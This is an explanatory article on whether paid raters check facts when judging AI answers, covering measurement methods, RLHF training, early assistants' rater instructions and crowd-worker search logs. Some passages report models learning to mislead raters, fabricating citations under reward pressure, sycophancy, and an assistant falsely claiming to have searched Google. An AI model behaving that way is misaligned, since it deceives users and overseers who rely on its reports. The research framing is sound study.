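# Whether paid raters search for evidence when they judge the facts in AI answers

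## What raters do, and how anyone can tell whether they checked

Companies that build AI models, and researchers who study them, pay people called raters to judge the models' answers. Some raters are crowd workers who pick up small tasks on marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Others are contractors at outsourcing firms, or doctors and programmers who judge answers in their own field.

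In many tasks, raters give a preference rating by choosing the better of two answers or giving one answer a score such as four out of five, without separately judging whether the facts are correct. In other tasks, they give a factuality label, which marks an answer or one claim in it as correct or incorrect. A claim is a single statement that can be true or false on its own.

Preference ratings feed a training method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same question. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score $r$. They tune it until its scores reproduce the raters' choices, usually on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

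$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The reward model receives only the rater's choice, so a rater who looked up every date and one who liked the bullet points supply the same kind of data. Developers then adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes style as the most compelling way to understand what the method does to a model.

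Factuality labels can train models too. For *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), raters highlighted the parts of an answer that no supplied passage supported, and the researchers used those marks to train reward models. Researchers also use labels to test AI judges. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people labelled about 200 claims for this purpose. One AI judge caught all 46 claims that one annotator had marked as unsupported. That is a good result if the annotator looked carefully, since an error that both the annotator and the judge overlooked would count as agreement.

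### One answer, judged in three ways

Suppose someone asks a model about taking a bicycle on the Harrow Point ferry, and the model answers, "Bicycles travel free. The ferry leaves every 30 minutes in summer and the crossing takes 20 minutes. The service started in 1911." The ferry and its details are invented for this example. The task also includes a two-year-old leaflet from the ferry company.

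| Claim | Truth | Plausibility judgement | Source check (the leaflet) | Open search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycles travel free | False: they now cost £3 | Passes | Passes, because the old leaflet agrees | Caught on the current fares page |
| Leaves every 30 minutes | False: every 40 | Passes | Caught | Caught |
| Crossing takes 20 minutes | True | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Started in 1911 | False: 1931 | Passes | Unsupported, because the leaflet has no history in it | Caught, if the rater finds a good local history page |

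In a plausibility judgement, the rater looks nothing up and relies on memory, the answer's tone or a general impression. Nothing in the ferry answer seems wrong, so all four claims pass in perhaps fifteen seconds. This method still finds some errors, since a rater who took the ferry last week would notice that the fare is wrong.

A source check means reading a document or citation that comes with the task or the answer. A rater who does this catches the error in the timetable but misses the one in the fare, because the leaflet gives the same wrong fare as the answer. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025), which labels each sentence in answers to queries from Tencent's search engine, has a category for such errors, "faithful but incorrect". A source check also can't settle the founding year, because the passages don't mention it. Under a rule that marks every claim missing from the passages,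 1911 and 1931 get the same mark.

In open search, the rater has to find the evidence, on the web or elsewhere. This can settle all four claims, though the rater can also land on a page that repeats the mistake. It is also expensive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), verifying claims from scratch with three annotators on each cost about $7.50 per claim, so checking the ferry answer would cost about $30. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid raters $3 for a tutorial and ten preference pairs, which is too little to expect the same work.

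Real raters mix these methods. Checking rate is the share of claims for which a rater consults any source. A rater who looks up only the fare and accepts the other three claims unchecked has a checking rate of one in four. Checking depth is how much a rater does for each claim they check, measured in queries, pages and time.

### Five kinds of evidence about checking, weakest first

Written instructions show little more than what a company wanted or allowed. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a reward model, could use a search engine or any of a long list of AI models while comparing answers. The guidelines in *From Faithfulness to Correctness* encouraged annotators to consult web searches and specialist databases. Neither set of instructions shows how many annotators actually searched. People can also disregard explicit instructions. *How Internet Search Undermines the Validity of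 Political Knowledge Measures* reports that 15% of respondents in a 2018 pilot for a major American election survey looked up answers after being asked not to.

Asking the raters is somewhat better, since a person knows whether they used a search engine that day, but they may not remember it well or admit it. In *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*, participants were supposed to answer political questions without using Google. Their later admissions of googling correlated at only .154 with software records of leaving the page, partly because people also leave pages for other reasons. Phone use gives a cleaner comparison. A meta-analysis cited in *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* found that fewer than 10% of self-reported screen times were within 5% of the device's record.

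Raters' explanations of their choices are even less reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 raters picked the better of two AI answers and then justified the pick. On 200 trials, the justification page secretly displayed the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, was shown an answer that calls Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". Wu tested memory for choices rather than searches, so the 91% figure does not carry over to searches. But when raters say they picked an answer because it was accurate, that is not evidence that they checked it.

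A clock records the time per task, so the measure doesn't depend on raters' honesty. A very short time can rule out a search, but a long one is weak evidence that the rater made one. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a pilot in which 46 crowd workers judged whether statements were true. Their median time was 230 seconds, and individual attempts ranged from 2 to 4,588 seconds. Two seconds is too short for a search, while the longest attempt could reflect a thorough investigation or a long break. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), a toolkit for running such tasks, flags outliers in both directions because a very quick worker may be a bot and a very slow one may not understand the task. Slower reading isn't a simple sign of care either. De Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed with each other had read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word) than raters who agreed (315).

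When raters must record a link, other people can check the evidence behind a verdict. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* required annotators to record a web address and the supporting passage for each verdict. Two more people used the recorded passages to recheck 50 claims, and all the label sets agreed on factuality for 94% of them. This agreement supports the first annotators' reading of the pages, but doesn't show whether better pages existed. The first annotators were also given a set of candidate evidence, so a link from that set may mean they checked a source without searching for one. A rater can also decide first and find a link afterwards, or ask a chatbot for one. The use of a chatbot is plausible, since *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a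 language model, although that was a writing task and the tools were much newer then.

Behavioural logs, which automatically record what a rater does during the task, are the best evidence available, but their value depends on what they record. Tools such as *MmmTurkey* (2016) have long captured clicks and keystrokes. A browser script can also record when someone switches away from the page. Using that method, *Looking up Answers to Political Knowledge Questions in Web Surveys* found that about 30% of respondents looked answers up, with differences by device and question format. Such a script links each switch to a particular question, which self-reports cannot do, as an analysis from YouGov points out. But it cannot distinguish a search from a glance at email, and it cannot detect searches on a separate phone. Logs of the actual queries and the pages opened remove much of this uncertainty,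 and a few studies of crowd workers have them.

Logs from inside the page can show whether a rater read a claim, which they must do before they can check it. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text and made 300 raters uncover it with the mouse. The raters often decided partway through, and the words they skipped tended to be near the ends of answers, especially answers they went on to reject. The ferry's founding year is also near the end of its answer. The set-up was unnatural, and it recorded no searches.

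### Why missed errors do not reveal the checking rate

A low detection rate (the share of planted false claims that raters mark as false) is not enough to conclude that the raters didn't search for evidence.

A well-known radiology study shows why that inference is unsafe. Researchers asked 24 experienced radiologists to search lung scans for nodules and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts that 20 of them did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

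The same point in symbols: let a rater check a share $c$ of the false claims, catch a checked one with probability $d$, and catch an unchecked one, by knowledge or luck, with probability $g$. Then

$$\text{detection rate} = cd + (1-c)g.$$

Take two teams, with invented numbers, and give each 100 false claims.

| | $c$ | $d$ | $g$ | Caught after checking | Caught without checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
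| Team A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32 |
| Team B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 30 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 32 |

Team B checks three times as much as Team A but gets the same score. Rearranging gives $c = (0.32 - g)/(d - g)$, so a detection rate of 32% is consistent with any checking rate from zero to one unless $d$ and $g$ are known. The two teams also need different remedies. If Team A checked 60% of claims at its present skill, it would catch 56 of the 100. Team B would catch only 50 even if it checked every claim, because its raters miss half the errors even after they open the page.

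A rater who marks one claim in five as false at random, without reading, also has $g = 0.2$. Only the verdicts on true claims would show that the rater was guessing.

There is good evidence that $d$ is below 1 in practice. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators had the relevant articles when they labelled claims, but the researchers still replaced the majority verdict on 19% of claims. Their reasons included missed evidence, split votes and claims that needed other articles. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that human annotators matched the correct labels on long factual answers less often than AI agents with checking tools did. The researchers call time limits and fatigue a plausible cause. But the gap in accuracy can't show whether annotators checked too little or checked poorly, and neither can studies in which raters miss errors in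 confident prose.

A researcher needs both planted errors and a log to separate the three quantities. Even then, comparing checked claims with unchecked ones requires care, because raters presumably look up the claims they already doubt, so the two groups differ from the start.

### What a model learns from unchecked ratings

A rater might compare the ferry answer with a rival that reads "Bicycles cost £3. I don't know when the service began." A rater who looks up the fare will probably prefer the rival, but one who doesn't will probably prefer the ferry answer, which is fuller, more confident and includes a year. When raters choose without checking, the reward model raises its score for the features their preferred answers share, and training pushes the assistant towards answers that look correct.

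Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave raters three minutes to judge a model's answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments), too long to read in full at an ordinary pace. In one version of the experiment, raters accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code. It never gave the reward model the story that the questions were about, and it gave the model in training a version so short that 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. When they fixed these faults in another version of the experiment and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared. They did not repeat the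 human study, and they accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The 65.1% is therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. The faulty set-up is still a useful example of judging by plausibility alone, because a reward model without the story can only go by how an argument sounds.

The same effect may appear in citations, because a fake reference looks as good as a real one until someone opens it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, measured fabrication in open models at 4.8% before the later stages of training and 56.7% after. A scoring model that saw only surface features of citations scored the later models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. Naboulsi's answer to whether reward causes the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", because obeying a request for sources could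 produce the same pattern. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theory of a related case, in which raters favour answers that agree with the user. Training amplifies this bias when agreeable answers are over-represented among those the reward model scores highly.

Developers may not notice bad ratings later, either. Wu flipped preference labels at random and retrained reward models. With 10% of labels wrong, the models' accuracy on the usual test fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Flipping labels on the closest comparisons did far more damage than flipping them on the easy ones. For a rater who doesn't look anything up, the choice between a true answer and a well-written false one is among the closest.

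## What the raters of early chat assistants were told about checking

In the first months of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, three companies published papers on how they had paid people to rate the answers of chat assistants. Google told one group of raters for LaMDA, a family of dialogue models, to look up every factual claim. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, OpenAI asked for truthful answers, but its published instructions did not mention looking anything up. Anthropic, whose paper covered an assistant meant to be helpful and harmless, did not expect its raters to do much fact-checking.

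### Google's rule for what needs a source

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) describes two kinds of rating that treat facts very differently. In one, crowd workers rated quality, meaning whether a reply made sense, was specific and was interesting. Google told them to use common sense and to reject a reply if anything seemed off, including its facts. The instructions don't mention searching, so a false claim that seemed fine would pass.

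Other workers worked on groundedness, Google's term for whether authoritative outside sources support a reply's claims about the world. To collect training data, they held about 4,000 conversations with the model, steered it towards factual topics, and reviewed its replies in four steps.

1. The worker decided whether the reply made a claim about the outside world. "I baked three cakes last week" needs no source, because the model is playing an invented character, but a birth date for Julius Caesar does.
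2. Workers reported whether they already knew the claim to be true. If three different workers all knew it, Google treated it as common knowledge and nobody consulted a source.
3. For claims that did need checking, the worker wrote down the search queries they would use.
4. The worker rewrote the reply using the search results, and added a web address if the information came from the open web.

The search tool passed a line of text to a calculator, a translator and a search system. The search system could answer "How old is Rafael Nadal?" with a bare fact, "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35". For other queries it returned short snippets of web pages with their addresses. A snippet is usually enough to check an age or a date, but it can leave out the sentence that qualifies a more complicated claim.

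LaMDA later used the same tool and was trained to imitate the workers' queries and rewritten replies. Google therefore had something close to a record of how the workers checked facts. Thoppilan and colleagues used it as training data and did not report how often the workers checked.

The common-knowledge rule in step 2 works well for obscure errors. In one conversation, a draft reply from LaMDA named the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne as an influence on the painter Joan Miró. But Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. It is very unlikely that three crowd workers would all think they knew that she inspired him, so under the rule someone would look it up.

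A widely believed falsehood is harder to catch. Suppose the reply is "If you have a heart attack, coughing hard can stop it." This is a first-aid myth, and a question about it appears in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The reply makes a claim about the world, so it reaches step 2. A worker who heard the advice years ago and never doubted it will report knowing that it is true, because a false belief feels the same as knowledge. If all three workers do this, the claim counts as common knowledge and nobody searches for evidence.

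If a share $p$ of workers believe a false claim, the chance that three workers picked at random all believe it is $p^3$. That is 1 in 8,000 for an error that 5% of workers believe, 1 in 8 for one that half believe, and 73% for one that 90% believe. A majority vote would be worse, since half the time it would accept an error that half the workers believe. But Google's rule still gives the least protection against the most common errors, which users of the assistant are likely to believe too.

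Thoppilan and colleagues describe the step more loosely in another passage, where a single worker decides whether a claim goes beyond "simple matters of common sense" and marks the reply as good if it doesn't. If one worker can make this decision alone, the chance that nobody searches for evidence about the myth could be as high as $p$. It may be lower in practice, because someone who believes the advice about coughing might still regard it as a medical claim that needs a source.

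The instructions for the raters who scored finished replies contain no exemption for common knowledge. Google told these raters to verify "each and every factual claim" with a search tool. They had to mark a reply as incorrect if any of it departed from the general consensus in the search results, or if it contained a link they could not open. A rater who followed these rules would look up the claim about coughing and probably find health advice that contradicts it. The form also made it slightly harder to skip the work, since raters who answered that a reply contained no factual claims had to type a justification.

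These instructions show that Google required raters to search, but not how many did. Some indirect evidence comes from a related experiment, in which Google asked crowd workers to write replies themselves, some with the search tool and some without. Those with the tool made well-supported claims more often, so at least some of them must have used it. But writing a reply is a different job from rating one, and Thoppilan and colleagues caution that the workers were not extensively trained and had no incentive to write high-quality replies.

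### Truthfulness without a search

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes part of the instructions that OpenAI gave raters for its final evaluations. Raters had to judge whether each answer was helpful, truthful (accurate and not misleading) and harmless. Examples of truthful behavior include not inventing details in a summary and not stating that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. Anyone who follows American news can reject the Clinton statement from memory. The printed instructions neither require nor forbid a search, and they give no example of a claim that a rater would have to look up.

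The rating form had a similar gap. It asked about violent content, sexual content, opinions and moral judgements, among other things, but had no separate question about false statements about the world. The closest question was about "hallucination", OpenAI's term for made-up information in tasks such as summarising. The prompt supplies the text in these tasks, so a rater can check the answer against it. On such tasks, raters found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's.

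OpenAI also gave raters different priorities for training and testing. In the final evaluations, raters put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks. They could still favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. When raters produced the training data, however, OpenAI had them put helpfulness first. The reward model therefore learned from choices in which a rater could notice an error in an answer and still prefer it for being more helpful.

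OpenAI also generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge. Ouyang and colleagues add in a footnote that raters sometimes used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. So some raters did use outside tools during the task, though the footnote concerns only translation. Raters also had to notice a gap in their knowledge before they would skip an item, and a rater who is sure that coughing stops heart attacks has no reason to skip the question or look it up.

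OpenAI told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning answers that admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. A rater can reward humility by reading the tone of an answer, but needs the facts to tell whether the doubt is justified.

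Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) state more openly, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that they did not expect workers to fact-check the models significantly. Anthropic's workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they chose the more helpful and honest one. The company mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant, but it told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. Bai and colleagues report that workers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work.

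Discovering a dead link takes one click, so this strongly suggests that workers weren't checking. It doesn't prove it, because Bai and colleagues don't count the cases, and a worker could have found the dead link and still preferred the reply for other reasons. In Google's test of LaMDA as a music recommender, by contrast, workers verified the links and marked replies with broken ones as unhelpful. They found a broken link in about 7% of replies.

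Bai and colleagues also give an example of a mistake that a reward model trained on such choices can make. Asked how American presidential elections work, the assistant apologises in one reply, admits that it doesn't know and suggests using Google. In the other reply, it first claims to have searched Google already, then gives a fluent explanation that puts the total number of electors at 270 and the votes needed to win at 250, when the real figures are 538 and 270. Anthropic's reward model scored the wrong explanation much higher.

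The example is limited evidence about raters. People wrote both replies by hand, while the reward model had learned only from text written by models, and Bai and colleagues think this may explain the failure. The reward model was also right in 86% of the comparisons in the same test. Still, it made the same kind of mistake all three times it was confidently wrong, rating a polished but misleading reply above an admission of ignorance.

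### How the companies chose and paid their raters

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Crowd workers without extensive training | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Crowd workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork |
| Selection | Not described for groundedness raters | Test of sensitivity to offensive content, ranking and writing | Spot checks of writing |
| Pay | Limited incentives for quality | 17 of 19 surveyed raters called it fair | Hourly pay easier on Upwork; per-task pay on Mechanical Turk |
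| Agreement | Limited comparison with expert labels | 73% with one another; roughly 75% with researchers needed at hiring | About 63% with researchers |

OpenAI and Anthropic did not choose raters for their ability to check facts. OpenAI tested whether candidates flagged the same sensitive content and ranked answers the same way as its researchers, and whether they could write a careful response to a sensitive request. OpenAI also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. Anthropic started with American workers who held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification. About 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data, and from this group Anthropic kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic guessed that people who wrote well would also judge answers well, and they did not filter workers by the quality of their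 ratings.

Agreement of 63% is not far above chance, since two people choosing between two answers by coin toss would agree half the time. Bai and colleagues call it poor, although they suspect that their sample of about 320 comparisons was unrepresentative. High agreement would not prove that raters had checked the facts, because raters who share a false belief also agree. OpenAI also hired a second group of raters without giving them the screening test, and they agreed with one another slightly more often (77%) than the screened group did.

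Pay probably affected checking too. A worker paid a fixed amount per task, unlike one paid by the hour, loses money by spending two minutes on a search. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could easily pay by the hour, but workers on Mechanical Turk produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it. The paper doesn't compare how often the two groups looked things up, so the effect of pay on searching is an inference.

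### The case for leaving it to the rater

Bai and colleagues argued that human ratings are most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to express but hard to turn into a program. Examples include judging whether a reply is tactful or answers the question someone meant to ask. They also hoped that a large, varied set of quick ratings would be about as useful as a smaller, carefully validated set. They didn't want to rely on ratings alone for honesty. They thought other techniques might train it more effectively, and they saw systems that retrieve and cite evidence, such as OpenAI's WebGPT, as a complement to their own work.

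Cost also makes it unlikely that OpenAI paid raters to do research. It had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each because using more would have been too expensive. Raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so checking them thoroughly would have multiplied the work.

Many prompts didn't call for research. Of those that customers sent to OpenAI, 45.6% were requests to generate text, such as a story about a bear at the beach, and 11.2% were requests to brainstorm. Open questions, which the model had to answer without a supplied text, made up 12.4%.

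This last argument is weaker than it looks, because a company can sort the prompts first, and the fewer factual prompts there are, the less it costs to check them. If 1,000 prompts have four answers each, and every answer contains four claims, there are 16,000 claims to check. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* reports a price of about $7.50 per claim, so checking them all would cost about $120,000. Checking only the answers to open questions would cost about $15,000. That is still a lot of money, and this approach would miss factual claims in answers to other prompts, such as a request for an essay on the French Revolution. Google's workers did this kind of sorting in their first step, separating claims about the world from everything else.

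Collecting more ratings doesn't solve the problem either, because it cancels out errors that differ from rater to rater but not errors that most raters share. Under the usual formula for reward models, if 80% of raters prefer a false answer to a true one, the false answer ends up with a score about $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.4$ points higher. More ratings from the same kind of people would only make that estimate more precise.

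The best evidence for the defence is that both models became more truthful. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Anthropic's training also improved the scores of its larger models, and Bai and colleagues think the instruction to reward honesty presumably helped. Many raters would reject a popular myth from memory. TruthfulQA is much weaker evidence about claims that few raters could judge that way, such as the year a ferry service began.

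Leaving aside current contract work for Google and OpenAI, the 2025 guidelines for Skywork-Reward-V2 and *From Faithfulness to Correctness* both mention searching, which OpenAI's printed instructions do not. Only the Skywork guidelines cover preference ratings, as InstructGPT's did. Those for *From Faithfulness to Correctness* cover factuality labels, so its annotators are closer to Google's groundedness raters. Under both sets of guidelines, raters choose when to search, whereas Google had already made searching compulsory for some raters in 2022. Optional searching helps raters who have doubts but does little for those who are certain of something false, such as that coughing stops a heart attack.

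## Crowd workers whose searches were recorded

In 2020 and 2021, researchers at universities in Italy and Australia published a series of experiments on how crowd workers search when they judge whether a statement is true. The workers were paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk and used a search engine the researchers had built for the task. Software logged their queries and the links they selected.

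These search logs have two limits as evidence about AI answers. The workers judged statements by people, such as politicians and Facebook users, not by AI models. They also had to support every verdict with a link, which nobody could do honestly without searching, so the logs measure how thoroughly workers checked but not how willing they were to look things up.

### Twelve minutes of pay

In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to judge 180 statements, 120 by American politicians and 60 by Australian ones. Professional fact-checkers had already rated them all. One was Rick Scott's claim that Florida ranked first in the nation for access to free prekindergarten, which PolitiFact had rated mostly true. Each worker judged nine of these statements and two controls, one obviously true and one obviously false. Ten workers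 judged each statement on each of three rating scales, which had three, six and 101 levels. The choice of scale made little difference to accuracy.

The search engine hid the fact-checkers' own verdicts on these statements. This was necessary because in an earlier experiment by La Barbera and colleagues without this filter, about 73% of workers had used PolitiFact's site to reach their judgements.

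In *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), Roitero, Soprano and colleagues used the same method on 60 statements about the pandemic, ten for each of PolitiFact's six ratings, which run from "true" down to "pants on fire". One false statement claimed that Bill Gates said church services could not resume until everyone was vaccinated. A true one described a photo of a crowded New York subway train during the stay-at-home order. Ten workers judged each statement, and each had to explain their verdict in at least 15 words. A third experiment, *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (2021), reused the 180 political statements and collected eight extra ratings of each, on matters such as precision and neutrality.

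| | Political statements | COVID-19 statements | Political statements, extra ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements per worker, with controls | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| Pay | $1.50 | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Paid time per statement at $7.25 an hour | 68 seconds | 93 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Minimum time per statement | 2 seconds | 10 seconds | 2 seconds |

The third row is calculated from the pay, which the researchers based on the expected length of the task and the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. At that rate, $1.50 pays for about 12.4 minutes (1.50 ÷ 7.25 × 60), or 68 seconds for each of 11 statements and 93 seconds for each of eight. The paid time per statement was actually shorter, because the $1.50 also covered a questionnaire about the worker's background and politics and three short reasoning puzzles. Workers earned nothing extra for correct verdicts.

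### Two or three queries per statement

The 100 workers who finished the COVID-19 task typed 2,095 queries for 800 statements, or 2.6 per statement. One query would have been enough to get the link the form required, so on average they searched more than they had to. They often reworded a query and searched again.

They also took much longer than their pay covered. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the same experiment, gives an average of 222 seconds per statement. Eight statements at that pace take about half an hour, so the workers earned roughly $3 an hour, even without counting the time spent on the questionnaire. The average may be too high, since a few workers taking long breaks can raise it a lot, and it includes the time spent writing the explanation. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, workers took an average of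 85 seconds to choose a verdict and find a link, close to the 90 seconds that their pay covered for everything.

Even 85 seconds per claim, the lower figure, is a long time by the standards of AI rating. At that rate, an answer with four claims, like the one about the Harrow Point ferry, would take about six minutes to check. It would take about 15 minutes at 222 seconds per claim. De Langis and colleagues paid raters $3 to judge ten pairs of answers. If each answer had four claims, checking all 80 claims would take about two to five hours.

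The logs cover only the researchers' own search engine, so they miss searches made elsewhere. A worker could open another tab, find the answer on Google and then return to the researchers' engine to get a link. The logs also can't show whether the evidence influenced the verdict, and the form in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* asked for the verdict before the link.

### From the first statement to the last

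Workers did less for each statement as the COVID-19 task went on.

| Position in the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 299 | 282 | 218 | 216 | 223 | 181 | 190 | 180 |
| Queries per worker | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Closeness to the experts' rating | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Time fell by 40% and queries by about a third. The last row is a score that gives partial credit for near misses, so calling a false statement "mostly false" lowers the score less than calling it "true". The score fluctuates but doesn't decline overall.

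Roitero and colleagues suggest fatigue, boredom or learning as reasons for the drop in queries. Learning fits the early part best, because more than half of the drop came between the first statement and the second, when workers had spent about five minutes on the task and had just found out how the search box worked. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, the time per statement also fell over the first few statements and then levelled off. Fatigue would presumably build up more slowly, but it could account for the gradual decline afterwards. A contractor who rates answers all day may also tire in ways that don't show up in half an hour and eight statements.

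The steady accuracy is harder to interpret. Workers may have learned to find the same evidence with fewer queries, or the evidence may have had little influence on their verdicts to begin with, so that searching less didn't reduce their accuracy. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group of workers who judged the same statements without searching.

Workers became slightly more likely to paste the entire statement into the search box, doing so 22 times for the first statement and 34 times for the last, and 245 times overall. Roitero and colleagues consider this number low and take it as a sign of effort. It is about 12% of all queries, but if no worker pasted the same statement twice, workers did this for almost a third of the statements. The 2021 paper elsewhere puts the share at under 2% of queries, which doesn't fit its own counts. Pasting a viral post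 is a quick way to find out whether someone has already debunked it, so it isn't necessarily lazy.

### The pages they picked

In the COVID-19 experiment, workers chose the first search result about 40% of the time, but 14% of workers went as far as the fourth page of results. Of the links, 12% led to Snopes, a fact-checking site, and 7% to FactCheck.org. News sites such as MSN, USA Today and Reuters were also popular, and 4% of links led to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

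The workers who judged politicians chose differently. Only 15% of the links they chose were the first search result, 13% were the second and 15% the third, and nobody went past the first page. Wikipedia supplied 17–23% of the links, depending on the rating scale, and YouTube 12–13%. Roitero and colleagues took the spread across the first page as a sign that workers were looking for a reliable source instead of clicking the first result. That is plausible, but random clicking would also spread their choices across the page.

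The written explanations in the COVID-19 experiment give a better idea of how workers used the pages they found. Of these explanations, 54% contained text copied from the page the worker had linked to, and most of those contained nothing else. Another 42% were entirely in the worker's own words, and 4% came from other sources, such as the task's instructions. Copied text suggests that the worker opened the page, although a sentence or two could also come from the preview in the search results.

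Verdicts with copied text had a slightly better closeness score (0.62) than the others (0.58). Roitero and colleagues suggest that better workers tend to read the page they select. However, the difference is small, and workers may simply find a sentence worth copying more often when the statement is easy to judge.

*The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* describes a program trained to predict the fact-checkers' verdict from each worker's ratings, their query, and the title, preview and domain of the page they picked. It was right 56% of the time on PolitiFact's six-level scale, compared with 17% for guessing, and the search data mattered more than the ratings. But none of the improvements over the baselines was statistically significant. Because ten workers judged each statement, the program may have used the search terms to identify statements whose verdicts were already in its training data.

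### Finding the answer and still getting it wrong

The workers did fairly well as a group. When Roitero and colleagues averaged ten verdicts on each COVID-19 statement, the averages rose with the fact-checkers' ratings. The averages did not distinguish between neighbouring ratings, such as "false" and "pants on fire", but they clearly separated the truer statements from the falser ones once the researchers merged the six ratings into two or three groups.

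Individual workers were much less reliable. Only one of the 100 gave all six real statements the same rating as PolitiFact, and 56 matched it on just one or two. Only 43% of workers gave the lowest rating to the control statement that the researchers had written to be clearly false, while 70% gave the highest rating to the clearly true one. Workers overrated the truth of a statement more often than they underrated it.

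This matters for training models because a comparison labeled by only one contractor, like most of those OpenAI used for InstructGPT, doesn't benefit from averaging.

For the 2021 paper, Roitero and colleagues read workers' explanations for 24 statements that workers kept misjudging. Sometimes the evidence was hard to find. One claim said that truck drivers were struggling to get food at fast-food restaurants, but by the time workers judged it, the problem had been solved and news coverage had shifted to a shortage of drivers, so workers guessed. Others searched carelessly and found an article about the wrong year's Mardi Gras.

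The more surprising errors came from workers who had found the right page. For 13 of the 24 statements, some workers based their verdict on one part of the claim or on how plausible it sounded. In most of these cases, the worker had found the correct rating on a fact-checking site and then adjusted it to suit their own opinion. Some, for example, excused the false claim about Bill Gates and church services as an exaggeration that conveyed how serious things were. Workers often found an article debunking an alarming claim about how the virus spreads but still chose a middle rating, sometimes because it seemed safer to assume the worst. Some workers rated four "pants on fire" statements "true" after apparently confirming only that the person had made the statement.

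In the formula for the detection rate, these errors lower $d$, the chance of catching a false claim after checking it. They would look perfect in a log, with a sensible query and a link to a reputable page that contradicts the claim. The last kind of error could be rarer with AI answers, because nobody needs to check whether the model said something. But a rater could still overrule the evidence because a claim sounds right.

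### The same task, four months running

The COVID-19 experiment first ran in May 2020. Roitero and colleagues repeated it in June, July and August with the same 60 statements and 100 new workers each time, and the quality of the work fell sharply.

| | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average seconds per statement | 222 | 168 | 182 | 140 |
| Empty answers, out of those inspected | 27 of 186 (15%) | 42 of 208 (20%) | 102 of 199 (51%) | 166 of 220 (75%) |

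An answer counted as empty if the link had nothing to do with the statement and the written explanation explained nothing. One such link led to a Wikipedia page defining the word "truthfulness", another to a site for making flashcards. The inspected answers all concerned the 24 troublesome statements, so the shares for the whole task may be lower. But these workers had passed the quality checks and gave a link with every verdict, so a researcher who only counted links would have concluded that they checked everything.

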